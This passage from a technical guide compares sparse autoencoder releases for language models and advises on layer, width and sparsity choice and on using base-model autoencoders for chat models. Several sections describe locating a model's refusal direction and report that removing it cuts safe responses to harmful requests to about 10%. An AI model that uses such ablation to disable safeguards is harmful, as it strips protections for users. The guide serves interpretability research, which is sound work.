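| Goodfire | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B | chat | 19 (8B), 50 (70B) | 64k (8B), not stated (70B) | 91 (8B), 121 (70B) | ReLU (8B), not stated (70B) |
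| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 1.7B, 8B, 30B-A3B; Qwen3.5 2B, 9B, 27B, 35B-A3B | base; chat for Qwen3.5-27B only | all | 32k to 128k | 50, 100 | TopK |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B, 8B | chat | all of 1.7B and 4B; 0 to 8 of 8B | 16k and 64k (1.7B), 16k (4B), 64k (8B) | 80 and 160 (1.7B), 80 (4B), 160 (8B) | JumpReLU |
| daMS2005 | OLMo-3-7B-Think | chat | 7, 15, 23, 31 | 128k, 160k | 64, 128 | TopK |
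| HuggingAnalist | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | chat | 17, 18, 19, 21 | 24k | not stated | ReLU |

Gemma Scope 2 is the obvious place to start for anyone free to pick the model, because it covers five sizes of chat model at every layer. Google DeepMind lists ten repositories of its weights, one for each base and chat version. The publications for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope, Goodfire's SAEs and Qwen-Scope also link to weights, but the one for Qwen3-Instruct SAE does not. He et al. wrote that its code and weights would follow "in the coming months", so it makes sense to check that they are out before planning a project around them.

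The middle L0 target in Gemma Scope 2 is available at only four depths. These are layers 9, 17, 22 and 29 in the 4B model, layers 12, 24, 31 and 41 in the 12B model, and layers 16, 31, 40 and 53 in the 27B model. All other layers have only the targets 10 and 100. The sample code on the 4B chat model's card, also by McDougall and colleagues, specifies layer 12 in the folder that should hold only the four depths. The code probably fails as printed, but the folder for all layers should have an SAE for layer 12.

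The overview in *Qwen-Scope* numbers layers from one, so its layer 19 is layer 18 in Qwen3-Instruct SAE. Two of the Qwen-Scope models are mixtures of experts, which run only some of their parameters on each token. Their 32k SAEs all have an L0 of 50 and their 128k SAEs all have an L0 of 100, so comparing the two widths can't separate the effect of width from that of L0.

The community releases call for more caution. daMS2005 trained on about 20 million activations per layer, while Gemma Scope used 4 to 16 billion tokens per SAE. HuggingAnalist gives no L0 or reconstruction score, so a user would have to measure both. The 240 SAEs that Li and colleagues released with FAST also lack L0 values, but they have reconstruction scores.

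The choice of suite can also depend on the language of the text being analyzed. When Lieberum and colleagues measured delta loss on different parts of the Pile, their SAEs did best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection of parliamentary proceedings. They suspect the SAEs did worst on Europarl because the training text was mostly English.

### Why so many layers are missing

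Each layer needs its own SAE, and SAEs are large. With M latents and a residual stream of n dimensions, the encoder and the decoder have M × n numbers each. Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.1 8B has 65,536 latents on a 4,096-dimensional stream, as Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) note in *At the Edge of Understanding*. That makes

2 × 65,536 × 4,096 ≈ 537 million parameters,

and the biases add only about 70,000 more. Covering all 32 layers would take about 17 billion parameters, over twice as many as the language model has.

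For Gemma 3 27B, a single 256k SAE has about 2.8 billion parameters, and a set for all 62 layers at one width and one L0 has about 175 billion. Gemma Scope 2 includes four such sets, because it has two L0 targets for each of the base and chat models.

Storing the activations also takes a lot of disk space. According to Lieberum and colleagues, the activations for 8 billion tokens at one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B fill about 100 tebibytes. Gemma Scope as a whole took more than a fifth of GPT-3's training compute. A company that wants SAEs for steering one model has little reason to train them on every layer, and a hobbyist can't afford to.

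Larger SAEs also need more memory. At 16 bits per number, Goodfire's 8B SAE takes about 1.1 GB, while a 1m SAE for Gemma 3 27B takes about 22.5 GB. Lieberum and colleagues found that running both the SAE and the language model at 16 bits instead of 32 barely changed delta loss, so there is little reason to load an SAE at 32 bits.

### How quality changes with depth

The ideal layer is one where the residual stream contains the information of interest and the SAE reconstructs the stream well. Published evaluations mostly measure reconstruction, and their results differ on how its quality changes with depth.

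He et al. spliced each of their residual-stream SAEs for Qwen3-1.7B into its own layer. The model kept most of its performance at layers 0 and 1. Delta loss was worst at layers 2 to 4 and gradually improved from layer 5 to the last layer, 27. Variance explained was substantial at every depth, so that metric alone wouldn't have revealed a problem.

They suggest that layers 2 to 4 are a transitional stage in which the model mixes features more heavily, but they didn't test this. Massive activations may also contribute. The Qwen team filtered them out when training on the base version of this model, while He and colleagues don't mention doing so. Their 8B release covers only layers 0 to 8, so if the same pattern holds there, a third of its layers are in the worst stretch.

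Llama Scope shows the opposite trend. In the comparison by He, Shu and colleagues, delta loss rises from roughly 0.1 to 0.2 at layer 7 to 0.16 to 0.28 at layer 15 and 0.3 to 0.54 at layer 23, depending on the SAE's width and type. But the SAEs explain a slightly higher share of the activation at layer 23 than at layer 7. He, Shu and colleagues divide the error by the squared length of the activation without first subtracting the mean, so their figures aren't comparable with FVU. In daMS2005's OLMo SAEs with 64 active latents, the normalized error rises with depth, from 0.275 at layer 7 to 0.303 at layer 15 and 0.344 at layer 23.

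There is no general rule about which depth an SAE handles best, so users have to look up the figures for their suite. Delta loss is better for comparing SAEs on the same layer than for comparing layers, because later layers can amplify or shrink an early error, whereas an error near the end reaches the output almost directly. Layers 0 and 1 may score well in Qwen3-1.7B only because their streams contain little beyond the token and its immediate neighbours, which does not help someone studying refusal.

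Comparisons between sites are unreliable for similar reasons. Lieberum and colleagues found higher delta loss for residual-stream SAEs than for MLP or attention SAEs. They attribute the difference to a single block's output usually being a small part of the stream, so even a large error in it has a limited effect. In Qwen3-1.7B, however, the attention SAEs did worst.

### Finding the layer that carries the concept

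Suresh and colleagues recommend choosing the layer on held-out data and expect middle-to-late layers to be the most informative. The released suites seem to reflect the same expectation. Goodfire's layers are both a little over 60% of the way through their models, and the four depths in Gemma Scope 2 are 25%, 50%, 65% and 85%.

A researcher can do most of this selection before downloading an SAE. To study refusal, He et al. computed Arditi et al.'s refusal direction at every layer and at several token positions after the request, then tested each direction on separate prompts. They kept a direction only if adding it made the model refuse at least some harmless requests and removing it barely changed the model's predictions on harmless requests (a KL divergence below 0.1). They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, where removing a direction may only suppress the words of a refusal.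 From the remaining directions, they chose the one whose removal left the fewest refusals of harmful requests.

This procedure picked layer 18 of 28 in Qwen3-1.7B and layer 19 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. It works for any behaviour that a researcher can illustrate with two sets of prompts and score automatically, and it takes far less compute than searching through SAEs at every layer. But it finds the best layer for a single direction, so a concept that the model spreads over several directions might show up better at another layer.

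### What width buys

At the same L0, wider SAEs reconstruct activations better in both Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. They can also give rarer concepts latents of their own. In Llama Scope's 128k SAE at layer 15, He, Shu and colleagues found a latent that fires only on Brexit. The most similar latent in the 32k SAE covers historical movements in general. Some of the extra width can therefore go to new concepts, but one example isn't enough to estimate how much.

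Much of the remaining width goes to feature splitting, in which several specific latents in a wide SAE replace one general latent in a narrow SAE. For example, separate latents for algebra and geometry may replace one for mathematics. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that the sparsity penalty may encourage this, because activating one latent for a frequent combination of concepts incurs a smaller penalty than activating two latents for its parts. To support research on feature splitting, they released SAEs with 16k to 512k latents for a middle layer of each of the two smaller Gemma 2 base models, with matching sparsity penalties.

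Splitting can happen in narrow SAEs too. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found two latents for the letter L in a 16k Gemma Scope SAE, one for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and one for tokens starting with a capital. Such a split is harmless as long as the researcher finds both latents. To detect splits, the team trained k-sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that use only the k most useful latents. They counted a split whenever one more latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. F1 combines precision (the share of the classifier's positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it catches), and a perfect score is 1.

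### Absorption

Feature absorption is harder to notice because the general latent still seems to work. Chanin and colleagues describe a case in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. Latent 6510 fires on most tokens that start with S, detecting them with an F1 of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short". Latent 1085, which is specific to that word, fires instead.

The "short" latent's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a linear probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's similarity. But on this token the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly as the main latent does on other S words, so it adds about the same amount of the "starts with S" direction to the stream. Zeroing it affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than zeroing any other latent. When the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from its direction,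 zeroing it no longer had a significant effect. So the model was using the first-letter information, which the SAE had put in the "short" latent instead of the main one.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, with higher rates in wider SAEs and at lower L0. Their measure probably understates absorption, since it counts only cases in which none of the main latents activate and a single other latent clearly dominates. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because attention has moved the spelling information to another token.

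Spelling is a convenient test because every token has a known first letter, but the mechanism should apply wherever one concept implies another. For example, a latent that appears to track refusals might not activate on refusals of medical questions, because a more specific latent for those already includes the refusal direction. A monitor that relies on the first latent would then miss those refusals.

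McDougall and colleagues recommend a width of 64k or 256k for most work with Gemma Scope 2. In their tests on the 1B model, wider SAEs performed better without a significant effect on automated interpretability scores. However, absorption could easily go undetected in these scores, because the grader scores each latent from a sample of texts, and an absorbed case lowers the score only if the sample includes one. The suite's Matryoshka training is meant to help with absorption, but its developers still list as an open problem whether it resolves feature splitting.

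### What L0 changes

The Gemma Scope 2 model card divides the L0 targets into "small" (10 to 20), "medium" (30 to 60) and "large" (60 to 150), and McDougall and colleagues recommend medium for most tasks. Each SAE's configuration file lists the exact value.

Variance explained is a poor basis for this choice. Doubling L0 in He and colleagues' Qwen3 SAEs barely changed it, even though delta loss generally improved. Similarly, when daMS2005 doubled the number of active latents from 64 to 128 in the OLMo SAEs at layer 23, the normalized error fell only from 0.344 to 0.330.

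A very good reconstruction score may just mean that the SAE isn't sparse. One SAE in *Gemma-4-E2B SAE Atlas*, a community release for a small Gemma 4 chat model, explains 97% of the variance, but it has 1,151 active latents on an average token. Those are hardly easier to interpret than the original residual stream activation, which has 1,536 dimensions.

### Can L0 be wrong?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE trained with a different one learns the wrong latents. Most papers instead treat the choice of L0 as a trade-off between short descriptions and accurate ones.

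An invented example shows how a low L0 could do this. Suppose feature A adds a vector a to the residual stream and feature B adds a vector b, where a and b are perpendicular unit vectors. A is rare overall but present on half of the tokens that have B. The SAE can use only one latent per token and already has one for A. What direction should the second latent have?

If the latent's direction is b, it reconstructs B perfectly when B is alone. When A and B are both present, the reconstruction misses one of them, which gives a squared error of 1. The average over tokens with B is 0.5. If the direction is about 0.53a + 0.85b instead, the squared error is 0.28 for B alone and 0.11 for the pair, an average of 0.19. Training therefore favours the mixed direction, even though the model represents A and B separately. If the SAE could use two latents per token, the pure directions would give no error,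 so mixing would not help.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested the effect of L0 on synthetic data with 50 known features, about 11 of which were active at a time. An SAE trained with an L0 of 11 recovered the features. An SAE trained with an L0 of 5 learned the wrong features, yet its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features and held to the same L0. The correct dictionary would therefore look worse than the wrong one on the usual plots of reconstruction against sparsity. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the expected error, so training moves away from it.

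Too high an L0 also made latents mix features in these simulations, but many latents stayed correct, whereas too low an L0 affected every latent. When two features rarely occur together, the latent for one picks up a negative amount of the other. An SAE that started with too high an L0 recovered when the researchers lowered the L0 to the correct value, but one that started with too low an L0 never fully recovered.

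Nobody knows the correct L0 for a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used k-sparse probing performance as a proxy. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32k latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B and tested them on more than 100 classification tasks. Performance peaked at an L0 of around 200 in both models. They note that published SAEs very commonly have an L0 below 100, even for large models, and conclude that most SAEs in use have too low an L0.

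They also propose a measure that needs no labels, the average overlap between decoder directions:

c_dec = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs of latents i and j.

When many latents contain some of the same features, their directions overlap more and c_dec rises. On the synthetic data, c_dec was lowest at the correct L0. In language models the minimum was sometimes broad, so the paper recommends the measure mainly for ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low. Using it requires several SAEs that differ in L0. Gemma Scope 2 has three L0 targets at each of its four depths, which is enough for a rough comparison. For the wider SAEs, c_dec can be estimated from a random sample of pairs of latents.

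### How much weight to give the argument

An L0 of 200 is well above the 30 to 60 that McDougall and colleagues recommend, and the evidence is mixed. In the earlier spelling experiments, also on Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found the cleanest first-letter latents at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. Precision was high but recall was poor at lower values, and the reverse was true at higher values. They caution against treating these ranges as optimal because the results varied considerably between letters.

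The spelling scores depend on a single latent per letter, while the classification results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B use 16 latents at once. By combining latents, a classifier can partly undo mixing that would still affect someone reading them one at a time. Classification F1 at that layer also varies little, from about 0.78 to 0.84, across L0 values from 10 to well over 2,000.

The synthetic experiments show convincingly why a low L0 is risky, and absorption also gets worse at low L0. That makes the "small" SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 hard to recommend for much beyond a quick look. The case for an L0 of 200 over 50 is weaker because it comes from two small base models and one kind of test. The best value may well differ by layer. It may even differ by latent, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs at an L0 of 750 that some latents were firing too often and others not often enough.

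Medium therefore seems a reasonable default for reading latents, with the large SAE at the same layer and width as a check. The large setting in Gemma Scope 2 is probably safe to use, since JumpReLU SAEs degraded less than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0 in the classification tests, perhaps because each latent has its own threshold. There is more reason to try the large setting for steering, because if a latent is a mixture, adding its direction pushes the model toward several concepts at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this explains some of the disappointing results with SAE steering, though they didn't test it.

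### An example: unnecessary refusals in Gemma 3 27B

Suppose a team wants to know why the chat version of Gemma 3 27B refuses some harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process. The model determines the suite, which is the chat-model version of Gemma Scope 2. The team could choose the layer, width and sparsity level as follows.

1. Collect a few hundred harmless questions that the model refuses and a few hundred similar ones that it answers. Set aside a third of each for testing.
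2. At every layer, compute the difference between the mean activations of the two groups. Check on the test questions whether adding this direction causes refusals and removing it prevents them. This step needs no SAE.
3. See how well the direction works at layers 16, 31 and 40, which have the full range of widths and L0 targets. Layer 53 has it too, but it is in the last fifth of the model. If one of the three does nearly as well as the best layer, use it. If the best layer is far ahead, use that layer's own SAE with 256k latents and an L0 of 100.
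4. Otherwise start with 256k latents and medium L0, which takes about 5.6 GB of memory at 16 bits. Train k-sparse probes to predict refusal, increasing k from 1, and compare them with an ordinary linear probe on the residual stream. If one to three latents come close to the linear probe, keep this width. If the score keeps climbing as k grows, the SAE has probably split the concept, and 64k or 16k may be easier to read. If even a few dozen latents fall well short, try 1m. Should that fail as well, the linear probe is the better tool for this question.
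5. Look at the refusals that the linear probe catches and the chosen latents miss. If the same few specific latents keep firing on them, absorption is a likely explanation, and those latents belong in the set.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with the large SAE at the same layer and width. If it leads to the same account of the refusals, stay with medium, which leaves fewer latents to read. If it doesn't, the latents' labels are still guesses.

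The team would have far fewer decisions to make with Llama 3.1 8B. Goodfire's chat SAE covers only layer 19 at one width and one L0, so steps 2 and 3 only require checking whether the refusal direction works at that layer. If it doesn't, the team can try a base-model SAE from Llama Scope at the layer where it does.

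## Using a base model's autoencoder on the chat model

Often the only published SAE for a chat model is one trained on its base version. If chat training didn't change the weights much, this SAE usually works tolerably well in the chat model's middle layers, with slightly worse reconstruction than an SAE trained on the chat model itself. The results are much less reliable at the last layer, on a few unusual tokens, and for concepts the model learned in chat training, which are often the reason for studying a chat model.

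### The original test

Most later work relies on *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, a 2024 interim report by Kissane and colleagues. For each of three model pairs, they trained one SAE on the base model and one on the chat model, at the same middle layer and on web text from the Pile. They then spliced each SAE into both models of the pair. The Mistral SAEs had about 131,000 latents and the others 32,768. The scores below come from 50,000 to 100,000 tokens of Pile text without chat formatting and exclude activations with unusually large norms.

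| Model | Own SAE: L0 | Delta loss | Variance explained | Counterpart's SAE: L0 | Delta loss | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 95 | 0.12 | 68.1% | 72 | 0.28 | 52.6% |
| Mistral-7B, chat | 101 | 0.08 | 69.2% | 126 | 0.10 | 60.9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, base | 22 | 0.36 | 74.4% | 44 | 0.38 | 69.9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, chat | 27 | 0.43 | 76.1% | 18 | 0.24 | 59.2% |
| Gemma v1 2B, base | 39 | 0.45 | 77.6% | 6,928 | 96.19 | −266,213% |
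| Gemma v1 2B, chat | 60 | 0.06 | 79.1% | 219 | 6.99 | −1,499% |

On Mistral's chat model, the base SAE adds 0.10 to the loss, only slightly more than the chat SAE's 0.08. But the base SAE uses 126 latents per token and the chat SAE uses 101, so the gap would presumably be wider if both used the same number. The chat SAE transfers less well to the base model, where it adds 0.28 to the loss, compared with 0.12 for the base SAE, although it also uses fewer latents there.

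### Why loss and variance disagree

On Mistral's chat model, the base SAE explains 60.9% of the variance, compared with 69.2% for the chat SAE. It leaves 39.1% unexplained rather than 30.8%, so its error is about 27% larger. Its delta loss is 0.02 higher, an increase of 25%. The difference in variance explained looks much more serious than the difference in loss partly because both are given in absolute terms, while the relative increases in error and delta loss are nearly equal.

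Kissane and colleagues also report the share of loss recovered, where the gap is very small (98.85% against 99.01%). This measure compares the SAE with setting the whole activation to zero, which raises the loss from 1.70 to 10.37. Nearly any reconstruction does well against that baseline, and they acknowledge that the comparison is unrealistic.

On the Qwen chat model, the base SAE explains far less of the variance than the chat SAE (59.2% against 76.1%), yet it raises the loss less (0.24 against 0.43). We would expect the two measures to differ somewhat, since a direction that shapes how the model replies to people might contribute a lot of variance but help little in predicting a web page, but that doesn't explain why the worse reconstruction gives better predictions.

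A likely explanation is that the base SAE partly undoes the chat training. Qwen's chat model is worse at predicting Pile text than its base model, with a loss of 2.99 against 2.29. An SAE that has only the base model's directions will tend to drop what chat training added, which may help on web text. The results on users' prompts fit this account. The chat model's loss on them was 4.20, and splicing in the base SAE lowered it to 3.69, while the chat SAE raised it to 6.55. Lieberum and colleagues were surprised to find that base SAEs sometimes lower the loss on user prompts in Gemma 2 9B too. Chat training doesn't teach a model to predict what users write, so a low loss on prompts is weak evidence that an SAE works well on the chat model.

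If this is right, a base SAE can score better on delta loss for web text or user prompts by deleting what a researcher wants to see. The chat model's own replies are a better test. On these, the base SAE did worse than the chat SAE for both models, adding 0.33 to the loss versus 0.30 for Mistral, and 0.69 versus 0.58 for Qwen.

### Three failures in the original test

Kissane and colleagues excluded massive activations from their evaluation. In Mistral's chat model, these were only 0.22% of activations, nearly all at the start-of-sequence token or at newlines. In Qwen's chat model, they were all within the first ten positions. An SAE seems to learn the massive activations of the model it was trained on, but not those of its counterpart. When the excluded activations were added back, the base SAE's mean squared error on Mistral's chat model rose from 1,327 to 724,350 and its variance explained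 fell to 32.2%, while the chat SAE's scores barely changed. On Qwen's chat model, the base SAE's variance explained fell to −160%, which is worse than always predicting the mean.

Replies are also harder to reconstruct than web text. Kissane and colleagues had the chat models answer about 50 instructions from the Alpaca dataset and spliced in the SAEs only at the reply tokens. For Mistral, the base SAE explained 49.7% of the variance and the chat SAE explained 54.4%, both well below their scores on the Pile. Neither SAE was trained on conversations, and since the chat SAE's score also fell, most of the drop must come from the kind of text rather than the change of model.

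On Gemma v1 2B, however, the transfer fails. The base SAE raised the chat model's loss from 3.13 to 10.12 on web text, and by 19.13 on the model's own replies. Lieberum found that the weights of the base and chat versions differ far more than those of other base and chat pairs. The failure is easy to detect because the base SAE activates 219 latents per token on the chat model, compared with 39 on the base model.

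### Repairing a base SAE

Kissane and colleagues fixed the Mistral SAE by continuing to train it on the chat model's activations. They used 5 million tokens, against the 800 million that they had used to train each SAE from scratch. The text was still the Pile, the learning rate was the same, and the batches were smaller (256 activations instead of 4,096). With the outliers included this time, the scores on Mistral's chat model were:

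| SAE | L0 | Delta loss | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, unchanged | 170 | 0.14 | 32.2% |
| Base, fine-tuned | 86 | 0.11 | 65.4% |
| Chat, from scratch | 101 | 0.08 | 69.4% |

The fine-tuned SAE is nearly as accurate as the one trained from scratch, and sparser. For Qwen, fine-tuning on 2.5 million activations raised the variance explained from −160% to 74.2%, compared with 76.2% for the chat SAE. The recipe was the first one tried for Mistral, with no tuning of the settings, so a better one probably exists. The experiments didn't include repairing the Gemma SAE or checking whether the fine-tuned latents were as interpretable as those trained from scratch.

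Fine-tuning on the Pile adapts the SAE to the chat model but not to chat text. It is probably better now to use conversations that include the model's own replies, as McDougall and colleagues did for the chat SAEs in Gemma Scope 2. Even the users' half of the conversations may help. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an SAE trained on 100 million tokens of user instructions alone reproduced the refusal direction better than one trained on 400 million tokens of web text.

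### Further fine-tuning, and a second failure on Gemma

In 2024, Mencattini, Florea and colleagues tested whether base SAEs also work on models with more specialized fine-tuning. They applied existing SAEs for the base versions of Gemma v1 2B and Mistral-7B to a Gemma model fine-tuned on Python code and a Mistral model fine-tuned on mathematics. The Mistral SAE transferred well, but the Gemma SAE didn't transfer at all.

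The negative results are weaker evidence against transfer than they seem. The Python model was fine-tuned from Gemma's chat model, on which base SAEs had already failed. A former Google employee guessed in the comments that Google had distilled Gemma's base and chat models separately, each from a different larger model, so the chat model isn't really a light revision of the base model. If the guess is right, it would explain why this pair behaves so differently.

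The researchers also compared individual latents by running the same text through the base and chat models and measuring how closely each latent's activations matched. The average similarity was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.39 for Gemma. About a tenth of the Gemma latents scored above 0.8, so a few may keep their meaning even when the SAE as a whole doesn't work on the chat model, though the researchers say this could be noise.

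They also suggest predicting transfer from the activations before using an SAE. The average cosine similarity between base and fine-tuned activations on the same tokens was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.67 for Gemma. Two models are too few to set a cut-off, but the calculation takes little compute, and a value near 0.67 would be a good reason not to use the base model's SAE.

Another commenter proposed looking for latents that fire in the base model but never in the fine-tuned one, as a sign of concepts the model had lost. One of the researchers replied that a single SAE can't show whether a latent stopped firing because the model no longer represents the concept or because it now represents the concept along a different direction. The same limitation applies when comparing base and chat models.

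### Tests on later models

Later tests mostly agree with the Mistral result. For Llama Scope, He, Shu and colleagues ran the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations from the WildChat dataset and spliced in their base SAEs at every layer. They saw no significant increase in L0 or delta loss except at the last layer. At layer 15, the wider SAE added 0.162 to the base model's loss but only 0.090 to the chat model's. They warn against concluding that the SAE suits the chat model better, since the chat text may be easier to predict from imperfectly reconstructed activations. They had no chat SAEs for comparison, so their test shows that the base SAEs keep working on the chat model, but not how much better a chat SAE would do.

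Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, found a similarly small change with Gemma Scope. A base SAE for Gemma 2 2B added 0.863 to the base model's loss and 0.886 to the chat model's. The SAE transfers well, but its reconstruction is poor even on the base model, where the added loss means that the correct token gets less than half its original probability.

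Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test in *Feature Drift*. They trained TopK SAEs with 65,536 latents on the base versions of six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths each. To separate the effect of the text from that of the model, they changed one at a time. Switching from web text to chat text while keeping the base model raised the FVU by about 5 percentage points. Switching to the chat model then added another 2 to 3. The text therefore accounts for roughly two thirds of the loss in quality, which fits the earlier refusal experiment, where the training text also mattered more than the model.

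Chat SAEs trained on chat text beat transferred base SAEs by about 9 points, despite having a quarter as much training data. Qwen2.5 was an exception, with very little loss in any setting. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data. If so, base SAEs should transfer better to chat models whose base versions were trained on a lot of chat.

Lieberum and colleagues compared SAEs trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 9B by applying both to the chat version. The base SAEs had a reasonable FVU on the model's replies, but they trailed the chat SAEs by more on replies than on user prompts, which is another reason to evaluate on replies.

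*DLM-Scope* (2026) also reports a problem at the last layer, in Dream-7B, a diffusion language model that fills in masked tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right. On the chat version of Dream-7B, base and chat SAEs performed almost identically at layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23. At layer 27, the deepest, the base SAE increased loss much more than the chat SAE did, especially on the model's own replies.

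A base SAE can still contain a useful direction at that depth. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) applied a Qwen-Scope base SAE to the last layer of Qwen3-1.7B's chat version and found a latent for the openings of refusals. Pushing the activation along that latent's direction made a refusal opener the most likely first word on all 30 questions tested, all of which the model had originally answered wrongly. But finding one useful latent doesn't mean that the SAE's full list of active latents describes the activation reliably.

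The evidence for reasoning models is less direct. The abstract of *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* reports that fine-tuning on reasoning mostly repurposes features the base model already has, and that steering the base model with the relevant features improved its performance by 3.46%. A base SAE may therefore contain many of the directions a reasoning model uses, but these findings don't establish how well it reconstructs the residual stream over thousands of tokens of reasoning.

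Researchers sometimes cite these results for more than they can support. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) applies base Gemma Scope SAEs to all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B's chat version and justifies this with the tests by Kissane and Lieberum. In its own checks, loss recovery is high on Wikipedia text and on a blend that is about two thirds web text, but these conditions favour a base SAE. Gemma Scope has chat SAEs for three of these layers, so comparing the main findings from base and chat SAEs at those layers would be a stronger check.

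### What chat training adds

None of the reconstruction scores show whether a base SAE has latents for particular chat behaviours. One way to find out what it might lack is to train a single dictionary on both models at once. A crosscoder does this. Its encoder reads the base and chat activations for the same token together and produces one shared list of latent activations f. Each latent j then has two decoder directions, one per model:

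x̂_base = Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ_base + b_base

x̂_chat = Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ_chat + b_chat.

If a latent's base direction has a length near zero, the latent contributes only to the chat model, and researchers call it chat-only.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many such latents are artefacts. Earlier crosscoders applied an L1 penalty to the lengths of each latent's base and chat directions. If a concept is present but weaker in the base model, the penalty can shrink its base direction to zero. The crosscoder can also represent a shared concept with two separate latents, one for each model, without increasing the penalty.

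To catch these cases, Minder and colleagues found the multiple of each chat-only latent's contribution to the chat model that best fits the base model's activations, then divided it by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents in an L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B failed stricter versions of this test. A BatchTopK crosscoder largely avoided the problem and found more latents that passed.

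The genuine ones are mostly about the conversation itself. One fires on requests for harmful instructions, another on prompts that involve stereotypes, and a third when the user states something false. A fourth fires on questions about feelings and experiences, and much more strongly if they are about the model. Its activation is 57 for "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?" Others track how long a reply the user wants, or whether the user has left out necessary information.

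About 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on the chat template's tokens, which are almost absent from the web text used to train a base SAE. These tokens strongly affect the chat model's behaviour. Minder and colleagues fed the base model's activations into the later layers of the chat model and measured how far its predictions shifted. Restoring the chat model's activations at the template tokens alone reversed the shift at least as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 top-ranked latents at every token. Over the first few tokens of the reply, adding that half reversed 50% of the shift, while adding the less specific half reversed 6%.

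### New concepts or old ones in new places?

Galichin and colleagues argue that chat training mostly changes when existing features activate, which they call feature drift. This can be true even though crosscoders find chat-only latents. Suppose that the base model has a direction for apologies, and that chat training makes the model activate it on the template tokens after a harmful request. The base model has nothing along that direction at those tokens, so the crosscoder could learn a chat-only latent for it. Minder and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, which can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that now activates on different tokens. A base SAE would have a latent for the old concept but not necessarily for the new one.

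Some of the evidence for drift is fairly weak. Galichin and colleagues selected the 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on depth, on which the base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. On these tokens, only 10% to 50% of the latents active in either model were active in both. But a TopK SAE always returns 100 latents, and small changes can easily replace the weakest of them. The SAE's reconstruction was also closer to the chat activation than the base activation was, but this is a weak test because the tokens were chosen for having dissimilar base and chat activations.

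Their refusal experiment is more convincing. In Gemma 2 2B, they ranked the base SAE's latents by how much more they fire on harmful requests than on harmless ones, once using the chat model's activations and once using the base model's. Only 5 of the top 64 latents appeared in both lists. They combined the 64 decoder directions from each list to approximate the chat model's refusal direction. The set chosen using the chat model's activations reached a cosine similarity of 0.51, and the set chosen using the base model's reached 0.34. In this model's 2,304-dimensional stream, 64 random directions would reach about 0.17.

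Removing the approximate refusal direction from the chat model cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as removing the real one did. Adding it to harmless requests caused refusals only about half the time. The base SAE therefore captures enough of the refusal direction to disable refusals, but it uses dozens of latents and still misses about three quarters of the direction's squared length. This agrees with an early observation behind *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, that a released Gemma Scope SAE for the same base model spreads the refusal direction over many latents.

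Someone with only a base SAE can reasonably test it on the behaviour in question. The test is to compute the chat model's direction for that behaviour at the last template token, in the same way as the refusal direction, and count how many of the SAE's latents it takes to reproduce it. If a handful are enough, the base SAE will probably do. If it takes dozens, no single latent is a good stand-in for the behaviour. The next thing to try would then be fine-tuning the SAE on a few million tokens of the chat model's conversations.

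## Checking that a downloaded autoencoder fits your activations

An SAE accepts any vector of the right length, so most loading mistakes produce plausible numbers instead of an error. A researcher who then finds no latent for refusal can't tell whether the SAE lacks one or the code passed it the wrong vectors. The checks below start with the quickest, and the later ones aren't very informative until the earlier ones pass.

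### Model, hook point, layer and scale

The SAE's configuration file or model card names the model it was trained on. Your model should match that one exactly, including whether it is the base or chat version. A 4-bit copy or a further fine-tune counts as a different model. A mismatch can be hard to see in the scores. On Mistral's chat model, for example, the SAE trained on the base model did only slightly worse than the one trained on the chat model.

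The hook point is where in the forward pass the code reads the activation. Gemma Scope 2 has SAEs for three hook points in each layer: the attention heads' outputs before their final linear map, the MLP's output after normalization, and the residual stream after the MLP. In Gemma 3, the heads' outputs have a different length from the residual stream, so using an SAE trained on one with activations from the other causes an error. The MLP's output has the same length as the stream, so the code runs despite the mismatch, but the FVU will probably be near or above 1.

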